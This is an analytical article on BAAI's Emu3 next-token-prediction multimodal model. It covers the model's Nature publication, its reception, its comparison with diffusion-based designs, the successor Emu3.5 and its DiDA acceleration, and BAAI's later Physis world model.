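The index measures output in two ways. Count gives an institution one point for every paper with at least one of its authors, which is the same standard a university applies when it claims Emu3 as its own paper. Share divides one point among the authors' institutions. The Emu3 preprint has 25 authors. If the journal paper had the same 25 and only Huang listed Peking University as an affiliation, the university would get a Count of 1, the same as BAAI, but a Share of at most 0.04.

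For an AI institute, Nature Index's choice of publications matters even more than its formula. Until 2026 the index covered 145 journals and no conferences, although AI researchers publish most of their refereed work at conferences. A single paper in *Nature* therefore did more for an AI laboratory's position than any number of conference papers. The new edition added 32 journals and one conference. Nature Index warns against using its figures alone to assess an institution or a person.

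BAAI is less bound by this system than a university. Wang told Dong that BAAI ignores titles and seniority, and it put Chen Boyuan, a 22-year-old undergraduate, in charge of a research centre. The average age of the Emu team's core members was under 30. But according to Dong, the people BAAI has recruited for its world models include young researchers with papers at leading conferences, so publications evidently still help someone get noticed there.

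### A trillion parameters without a journal

On 4 February 2026, a week after the Emu3 paper appeared online, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a one-trillion-parameter model for scientific work. Like BAAI, the laboratory is a state-backed research institute, but it let anyone download the model before any journal had reviewed it. The technical report, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), followed as a preprint in March.

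Intern-S1-Pro has 125 times as many parameters as Emu3 but uses only a fraction of them at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so parts of the network are split into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. According to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), Intern-S1-Pro uses eight of its 512 experts, and about 22 billion parameters, at a time. That is less than three times as many as Emu3, which uses all 8 billion of its parameters for every token.

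The laboratory also claimed a first, calling Intern-S1-Pro the "first one-trillion-parameter scientific multimodal foundation model". BAAI's WuDao 2.0 passed a trillion parameters in 2021, so this claim, like the one about Emu3, depends on its qualifiers. The laboratory also reports that the model can do more than 100 specialised tasks in fields such as chemistry and the earth sciences, and solve problems at the level of the international mathematics and physics olympiads.

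Model size soon became a less meaningful measure of achievement. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* reports that the laboratory's later model, with 35 billion parameters, performed about as well as Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks. Model rankings also go out of date quickly, so Emu3's 2024 VBench result cannot establish how it would rank among the video generators of 2026.

An open release is better evidence that a model works, because outsiders can test it themselves, but it doesn't establish that the method is new or that the comparisons in the technical report are fair. By June 2026 BAAI had released more than 200 open models, with over a billion downloads, according to Leiphone, up from nearly 600 million in March 2025. One user can download a model many times, so these figures indicate interest rather than the number of users.

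Referees at a leading AI conference are at least as well qualified as *Nature*'s to assess the Emu3 paper. Publication in *Nature* adds recognition among scientists in other fields, officials and the general public. It therefore helps BAAI more with its funders than with other AI researchers, who have been able to read the preprint and run the model since 2024.

### What would make it a milestone

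BAAI calls Emu a milestone, and Chinese newspapers presented the paper as one. In the sense of a first of its kind, the description is fair for general-purpose models, if one accepts the restriction to research institutions.

In a stronger sense, a first would be a change in what such institutions can do. If Emu3 brought about such a change, it did so when BAAI released the model in October 2024, because acceptance by a journal gave the institute no new abilities. Chinese institutes could already build large models, as WuDao had shown. Emu3 showed that an institute could take a method that had produced mediocre pictures at Meta and make it competitive with good specialised models. That technical advance is a reason to celebrate the model more than its publication.

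"Milestone" can also mean a change in how others judge these institutions, and publication could contribute to that. The term has an administrative use as well as a rhetorical one, because Beijing's city government assesses institutes like BAAI by milestones. At the June conference, Huang said the city had given BAAI autonomy and ten years of stable support from its founding in 2018. That period ends in 2028. Officials can appreciate a *Nature* paper without understanding tokenizers, and it may help when they decide what happens after that.

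There is little sign so far of a wider change. In October 2026 *Nature* published an article on the rise of Chinese science, and Xinhua's *中国科研实力迅速提升* (2026) summarised it for Chinese readers. The summary gives DeepSeek's language model as its example of a breakthrough in AI, describes private companies as becoming an important force in Chinese innovation, and doesn't mention BAAI. The full article may give BAAI more credit, but nine months after publication Emu3 had not become the obvious example of Chinese AI research, even in a state news agency's summary of an article from the journal that published it.

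### What one paper can prove about institutes

The case for giving the paper weight is that a single example is enough to prove that a public institute can do large-model research. BAAI, with public support, chose a route that most of the field doubted, trained its own transformer from scratch and produced work that passed review at a demanding journal. This counts against the view, which sceptics could argue, that large models had become too expensive and too dependent on engineering for anyone but companies. Intern-S1-Pro strengthens the case, since a second public institute trained a model of a size that few companies attempt.

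The results from BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory show what is possible at a Chinese institute, but these two are among the best supported in the country, so their results reveal little about the others. Companies build China's strongest models, and BAAI has left language models to them entirely. Even the Shanghai laboratory built its newer model by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5 further on scientific material.

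The people who worked on WuDao complicate any comparison between institutes and companies. Huang recalled at the conference that in 2020 BAAI had brought together more than a hundred researchers to work on large models. They included Tang Jie, a founder of the AI company Zhipu, which already existed by then, and Yang Zhilin and Liu Zhiyuan, who later founded or co-founded Moonshot AI and ModelBest. All three would presumably have had successful careers without BAAI, and Huang has an interest in claiming some of the credit. Still, if the institute gave them early experience with large models, part of its contribution is now in companies' products and would not show up in a list of *Nature* papers or a ranking of institutions.

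## Reception abroad and in later research

Most researchers outside China came across Emu3 in the autumn of 2024, as a preprint and a free download. By the time *Nature* published the paper, the model had been available for over a year and BAAI had already released a successor. The reaction to the preprint is therefore a better guide to foreign opinion of the work than the reaction to the *Nature* paper.

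### The preprint in 2024

The preprint appeared on Hugging Face on 30 September 2024, three days after the team posted it, and ranked first among the site's papers of the day. The ranking is based on users' votes, which show interest in the paper but not whether anyone had tested the model.

One commenter there doubted that the design was new. The commenter saw only two main differences from VideoPoet, Google's token-based video generator: Emu3 had no second stage to raise the resolution, and it did not use a ready-made text encoder. Both seemed superficial to the commenter, who thought the choice of tokenizer was the real difference and wanted the team to discuss it. This criticism is largely right about video generation, especially as the team also enlarged Emu3's clips before scoring them, but it does not address Emu3's other main function, answering questions about images.

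Another reader called Emu3 the most important research in months, but noted that the team had compared it with LLaVA-1.6 and not with stronger models for understanding images, such as Qwen-VL and Pixtral. Nearly tying with LLaVA-1.6 is less impressive if better models were available.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 386* on 7 October that Chinese researchers had trained a multimodal model in the simplest possible way (Clark, 2024). "There isn't any particular magic to Emu3," he wrote. He meant this as praise, since the team had left out complicated architectural tricks and still got output of "compelling quality". Zhidx, which quotes Clark in Chinese translation, also credits him with a remark about the design's potential for scaling, but in the English original Clark is quoting BAAI.

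Clark predicted that people would add further kinds of data to such models, including sound, 3D data and perhaps radar. This resembles Huang's view that one method can handle everything, but is a weaker claim. Clark was looking for the simplest way to put different data into one embedding space, a shared system of vectors in which a model can relate a word to a picture. Such a space doesn't require discrete tokens, since Meta's Transfusion, which combines next-token prediction with diffusion, also has one.

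The Batch, a newsletter from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, covered Emu3 in three sentences in its companion brief, Data Points. The item, *Emu3 claims “next-token prediction is all you need”*, came first in that edition. It repeated BAAI's claim that Emu3 outperformed SDXL, LLaVA-1.6 and Open-Sora 1.2, citing the institute's own GitHub page. The Batch did not analyse Emu3 in depth that week.

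Jiang, writing in the *South China Morning Post* in 2024, was more careful and attributed the performance claims to BAAI. He described the release as part of China's effort to narrow the gap with American companies despite restricted access to advanced chips. He also placed BAAI among the first Chinese "firms" to launch a multimodal model, apparently giving little weight to the distinction between firms and research institutions on which the claim about *Nature* later depended.

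### The *Nature* article in 2026

An English-language web search for reactions to the *Nature* article returns little beyond Geopolitechs, translations of Zhidx's report on the technology site 36Kr, and automatic summaries. News archives and subscription newsletters may contain more, so the search results are weak evidence of how many people abroad noticed the paper.

Geopolitechs published a translated interview from The Intellectual, a Chinese outlet, with a short introduction that summarises the paper and repeats the claim of a first. English-speaking readers therefore got the account of BAAI's chairman, Huang, rather than an outside assessment. The Chinese interviewer did press him, pointing out that Emu3's approach was still experimental and asking what was missing for a true world model. Huang replied that the gap was in the data. He said current training material largely lacks the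 physical properties of things, such as whether a wall is concrete, wood or glass, and that models should also learn from scientific experiments and measurements of molecules. He did not mention any limitation of next-token prediction itself.

The lack of foreign coverage may be partly because the Emu3 article contained little news. DeepSeek's R1 paper had included new information for foreign journalists to report, above all the training cost. The Emu3 article disclosed nothing comparable, and its main results had been public since 2024.

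### Who has used Emu3

By April 2025, BAAI's GitHub code repository for Emu3, *Next-Token Prediction is All You Need* (2024), had 2,061 stars and 79 forks. Users star a repository to bookmark it or show approval, and fork it to make their own copy of the code, usually so they can change it. Projects on GitHub normally have many more stars than forks.

Hugging Face links eight models and seven small web applications to the preprint. Some of the eight models must be BAAI's own, since the institute released separate versions for generating and for answering questions, plus the tokenizer. Interest in the successor was modest at first. BAAI's download page for *Emu3.5* (2025) shows 667 downloads in a month and three versions that users had trained further. The model's size is one obstacle, because BAAI recommends at least two graphics processors to run it.

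These figures measure popularity among developers more than influence on research. The clearest scientific use of Emu3 is the robot model UniVLA, which shows that the design transfers to a new task. But Emu3's project lead co-wrote the UniVLA paper, so it isn't an independent use. Other researchers have worked on the Emu family's main weakness, slow image generation. *ScanAR*, for example, is about speeding it up in Emu3.5.

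### Tokens for text, diffusion for pictures

The main rival to Emu3's design is still Transfusion's, which uses diffusion for pictures. Five weeks after the *Nature* paper appeared, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) published a much more detailed study of the Transfusion design, *Beyond Language Modeling*. The team, from Meta and New York University, includes Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models lead to general intelligence.

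The study uses flow matching, a variant of diffusion that mixes a clean image representation z₀ with noise ε in simpler proportions:

zₜ = (1 − t) · ε + t · z₀

There is only noise at t = 0 and only the picture at t = 1. The network estimates z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture, rather than the noise itself. Generating an image takes 25 steps. The total loss is the usual next-token loss for text plus three times the squared error for images.

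Most other unified models start from a finished language model. Tong and colleagues trained theirs from scratch because, they argue, starting from a finished model makes it hard to tell what the network learned from the mixed training and what it had learned before.

Some of their findings support BAAI's belief in one model for everything. They trained a combined model, a text-only model and an image-only model with the same amount of computation. The combined model predicted text slightly better than the text-only model (perplexity of 13.3 against 13.6, where lower is better) and beat the image-only model on DPG-Bench (0.622 to 0.598). Learning to generate images need not make a model worse at language, and each skill may help the other a little.

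Tong and colleagues also offer an explanation for the interference that earlier researchers had seen. Their model handled language as well as before or slightly better when they added video without captions, but slightly worse when they added captioned pictures. They therefore attribute the interference to the captions, whose language differs from that of ordinary text, rather than to the pictures. Zhou and colleagues had suspected in the Transfusion paper that image tokens compete with words for the model's capacity. Both explanations could be right, since Tong and colleagues used no image tokens.

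For the same reason, the study is only indirect evidence on Emu3's design. The team compared three kinds of visual input, all consisting of continuous values: raw pixels, the output of encoders that compress a picture so that a decoder can rebuild it, and the output of semantic encoders, which capture what a picture shows. SigLIP 2, a semantic encoder trained to match pictures with text, did better than the compressing encoders at both generation and understanding. Emu3's tokenizer belongs with the compressing encoders because it was trained to rebuild pictures accurately. The result suggests that Emu3 could have used a better representation, but discrete tokens can also be based on a semantic encoder.

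For a given amount of computation C, there is a best model size N and a best amount of training data D. Tong and colleagues estimate that D should grow in proportion to C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for images. The ideal ratio of image data to text data would therefore grow with model size, roughly as N^0.57. It would be 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with a billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. A single large network would then have to train on too little image data or too much text.

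Mixture-of-experts models, such as Intern-S1-Pro, halve the gap between the two kinds of data in how the best model size grows. Neither Emu3 nor Emu3.5 is a mixture-of-experts model. If the same imbalance holds for discrete image tokens, which this study did not test, it would affect a much larger Emu model.

In their review of earlier research, Tong and colleagues associate discrete image tokens with "early work" and say that recent work incorporates diffusion. They evidently count Emu3 as early work, and they explicitly group Emu3.5 with Transfusion. They treat the choice between the two designs as settled, though their experiments did not compare them. The direct evidence is still the matched comparison by Zhou and colleagues, which favoured diffusion but used Chameleon's older method for image tokens.

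### What BAAI changed in Emu3.5

In October 2025, three months before the *Nature* paper, BAAI described Emu3's successor in the preprint *Emu3.5* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Xinlong Wang again led the project, and Wang Zhongyuan and Huang were again the two most senior names. The model has 34.1 billion parameters and trained on about 13 trillion tokens. More than half of the training mix came from internet videos, which the team converted into still frames alternating with transcripts of the speech, keeping one frame every 3.7 seconds on average.

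Emu3.5 was still pretrained by next-token prediction, with the same half weight for visual tokens as in Emu3, but much else was different. Emu3 had been trained from scratch, which BAAI had advertised and Clark had singled out, while Emu3.5 started from Qwen3, a finished language model from Alibaba. That was a sensible way to save computation, but it introduced the uncertainty that Tong and colleagues wanted to avoid, because one cannot tell from Emu3.5 how much a model learns about language from mixed sequences alone.

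Emu3.5's new tokenizer uses one token for each square of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512-by-512-pixel picture takes 1,024 tokens instead of Emu3's 4,096. The codebook grew to 131,072 entries, which gives each token 17 bits instead of 15, but the whole picture still takes only about 17,400 bits, less than a third of what Emu3 used. To make each token more informative, the team trained the tokenizer partly to reproduce features from SigLIP, the predecessor of the encoder that did best in Tong and colleagues' comparison. Emu3 had deliberately avoided encoders of this type. Emu3.5 used one in training, though the finished model runs without it.

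BAAI also brought back diffusion as an option for converting tokens into pixels. Users can choose between an ordinary decoder and a diffusion decoder that BAAI developed from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The diffusion decoder produces pictures at twice the resolution. In a test of reconstructing pictures that contain text, it kept 51 per cent of the text legible, compared with 42 per cent for the ordinary decoder, but its pictures were slightly less similar to the originals overall.

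The change was greater for video. Emu3 predicted tokens for a whole clip, whereas Emu3.5 predicts them only for key frames. A separate diffusion network, which BAAI developed from Alibaba's video model Wan2.2, then produces the continuous video from them. Emu3's one clear advantage over Transfusion had been that it generated video without diffusion, and Emu3.5 no longer does.

### How good Emu3.5 is

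Cui and colleagues report that Emu3.5 is comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google model known as Nano Banana, at generating and editing images. Their figures bear this out:

| Test | Emu3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Qwen-Image family |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneIG, English prompts | 0.564 | 0.550 | 0.539 |
| OneIG, Chinese prompts | 0.529 | 0.337 | 0.548 |
| ImgEdit, editing | 4.41 | 4.28 | 4.35 |
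| GEdit-Bench, editing | 7.59 | 7.10 | 7.56 |

Emu3.5 performs about as well as Alibaba's Qwen-Image, which Cui and colleagues class as a diffusion model. This is a much stronger result than Emu3's rough equality with SDXL. Other token-based generators remained far behind. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, for example, scored 0.267 on OneIG's English prompts.

Emu3.5's lead over Gemini on OneIG's English prompts comes entirely from writing text inside pictures, one of five measures averaged into the overall score. Emu3.5 got 0.994 on that measure and Gemini got 0.894. On the average of the other four, Gemini was slightly ahead, 0.464 to 0.456. Emu3.5 also tied for the lowest diversity score, so its pictures for the same prompt tend to look alike.

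BAAI had trained for such skills directly. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning, with rewards for writing that a text-recognition program could read, for beauty, and for how well the picture matched the prompt. Such training is standard and legitimate, but it means the scores don't show what next-token prediction achieves by itself.

The evidence is weaker for the abilities that led BAAI to call Emu3.5 a world model. Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT to choose between Emu3.5's output and Gemini's on four tasks that mix text and pictures. On illustrated stories, Emu3.5 won 49 per cent of the comparisons and lost 41 per cent. It did best at showing the steps of a robot's task, winning 67 per cent.

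But the team had trained Emu3.5 on nearly a million robot sequences in this format. About a third of the test cases came from the validation part of the team's own data, and it made most of the others by altering images with Gemini. The team used ChatGPT to check whether the pictures respected physical laws, and the test did not require a robot to carry out the plan. The team describes the new abilities as "still under-evaluated".

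Huang draws a larger conclusion from Emu3.5, telling his interviewer that as parameters, data and computing power increase, the model begins to understand and predict the physical world. The preprint shows that the model's prediction errors fell throughout the first stage of training, including on kinds of material outside the training data. More training therefore helped, but these results are for a model of only one size. Demonstrating the scaling law Huang describes would require testing models of different sizes.

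The Emu3.5 preprint also lacks a section on answering questions about images, although the training data included 3.7 million examples of that task. BAAI's central claim in 2024 was that one method could handle both understanding and generation, but for Emu3.5 it published extensive evidence only for generation.

### Generating a picture all at once

Without modification, Emu3.5 is slow. BAAI warns on the download page that each image may take several minutes. In the preprint, BAAI speeds up the model with Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA), a short extra round of training on a few billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the number used in pretraining.

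During this round, each picture appears in the sequence twice, once clean and once with noise. A token in the noisy copy can draw on everything before the picture and on all the other noisy tokens, both before and after it. The network learns to restore the clean tokens. To generate a picture, it fills the whole grid with provisional tokens and then revises them together over several passes. It still writes text one token at a time.

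| Model and method | Picture size | Tokens | Time, basic software | Time, optimised software | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, token by token | 720 × 720 | 8,100 | 260 s | 68 s | 0.66 | 80.6 |
| Emu3.5, token by token | 1024 × 1024 | 4,096 | 512 s | 120 s | 0.86 | 88.3 |
| Emu3.5 with DiDA | 1024 × 1024 | 4,096 | 22 s | 10 s | 0.86 | 87.5 |

BAAI's figure of 20 times faster is close to the 23-fold gain with the basic software. With software optimised for both methods, the gain is still 12-fold, and the quality hardly drops. Outsiders could not check this at first, because in November 2025 the download page still had only the two slow models, and BAAI was promising the accelerated version for later.

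Cui and colleagues call Emu3.5 the first autoregressive model to rival closed diffusion models in both speed and quality, but it reaches that speed only when it stops generating images autoregressively.

This weakens some parts of the case for next-token prediction more than others. Next-token prediction still looks effective as a training method, since it taught Emu3.5 nearly everything the model learned in pretraining, and a brief adaptation was enough to use that knowledge in a different way. DiDA also supports the case for discrete tokens, because it works on the same tokens as before.

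Token-by-token prediction takes far longer to generate images, with almost no gain in quality, so the left-to-right order seems to contribute little to the finished picture. The results also count against Huang's contrast between the two methods, in which diffusion produces realistic images but does not focus on the relationships between the objects in a scene. With DiDA, his institute's model arranges objects by a form of diffusion and gets the same score on GenEval, which tests such relationships. The results do not address his doubts about diffusion for language, because BAAI did not change how the model generates text.

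The diffusion decoders weaken the case for discrete tokens because both produce continuous values. BAAI added them to improve fine detail and because Emu3.5's tokens represent only occasional frames of a video. A better tokenizer might make the image decoder unnecessary, and the team lists better compression and more faithful reconstruction among its next goals. For now, Emu3.5 depends on diffusion models, which Emu3 was supposed to replace, for its best text rendering and all its continuous video.

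### From tokens to physical states

In June 2026 BAAI presented Physis-v0.1, which it calls a general world foundation model, for uses such as industry, robotics and physical simulation. Its stated aim is to predict the next physical state instead of the next token. Wang Zhongyuan told Dong and other journalists that this requires physical correctness, a traceable link between actions and their effects, and consistency over long periods.

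Wang warned that a video generator can produce a convincing herd of flying pigs, and that a robot that learned from such a model might believe it could fly too. He tests consistency with a clock that goes out of view and should show that time has passed when the camera returns. According to Wang, Physis can do this, and it also reproduces the way light bends through transparent objects. He presented these as demonstrations, without scores, and called the model "very early".

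Wang insisted that "video generation is not a world model". By that standard, BAAI's description of Emu3 as a world model was generous. Wang partly conceded this, saying that when the team first discussed Emu, it combined only text, images and video, without sound or actions, and left the stricter physical constraints unsolved. He described the new work as both a continuation and an extension.

He also sorted existing world models into four groups, centred on language, pixels, three-dimensional structure or visual representations. The last group includes LeCun's JEPA models, which predict a compressed representation of what comes next rather than its pixels. LeCun had promoted world models at BAAI's 2023 conference, where he called large language models a dead end. BAAI is now trying a fifth approach that combines the language-centred and representation-centred groups. The model is meant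 to have one latent space, an internal system of representations, from which it can decode different kinds of data.

Wang did not tell the journalists whether the states in this space are discrete tokens. Latent representations usually consist of continuous values, as JEPA's do. If Physis also uses continuous values, BAAI has dropped Emu3's token format, but if the states are tokens, Physis may be closer to Emu3 than the new slogan suggests.

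Huang's claim that next-token prediction is the general route can still hold after this change if read broadly. He told Geopolitechs' readers that every intelligent system "uses the past to infer the future". A model that predicts the next physical state does that, but so does the model that Tong and colleagues built. They describe it as a single autoregressive network that predicts the next token for text and uses flow matching to predict the next visual state for images. If the claim also covers BAAI's rivals, it is not a reason to prefer Emu3's design.

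Taken narrowly, the claim is that a model should turn every kind of data into discrete tokens and needs only to predict the next one. This is what the preprint's title meant and what made Emu3 distinctive. BAAI kept to this approach for pretraining Emu3.5, but not for generating images quickly or for generating continuous video. Wang's contrast between tokens and physical states goes further, because it concerns what a model should learn to predict. He acknowledged that the new route might fail, and that in two years he might be telling the same journalists which parts of it BAAI had got wrong.
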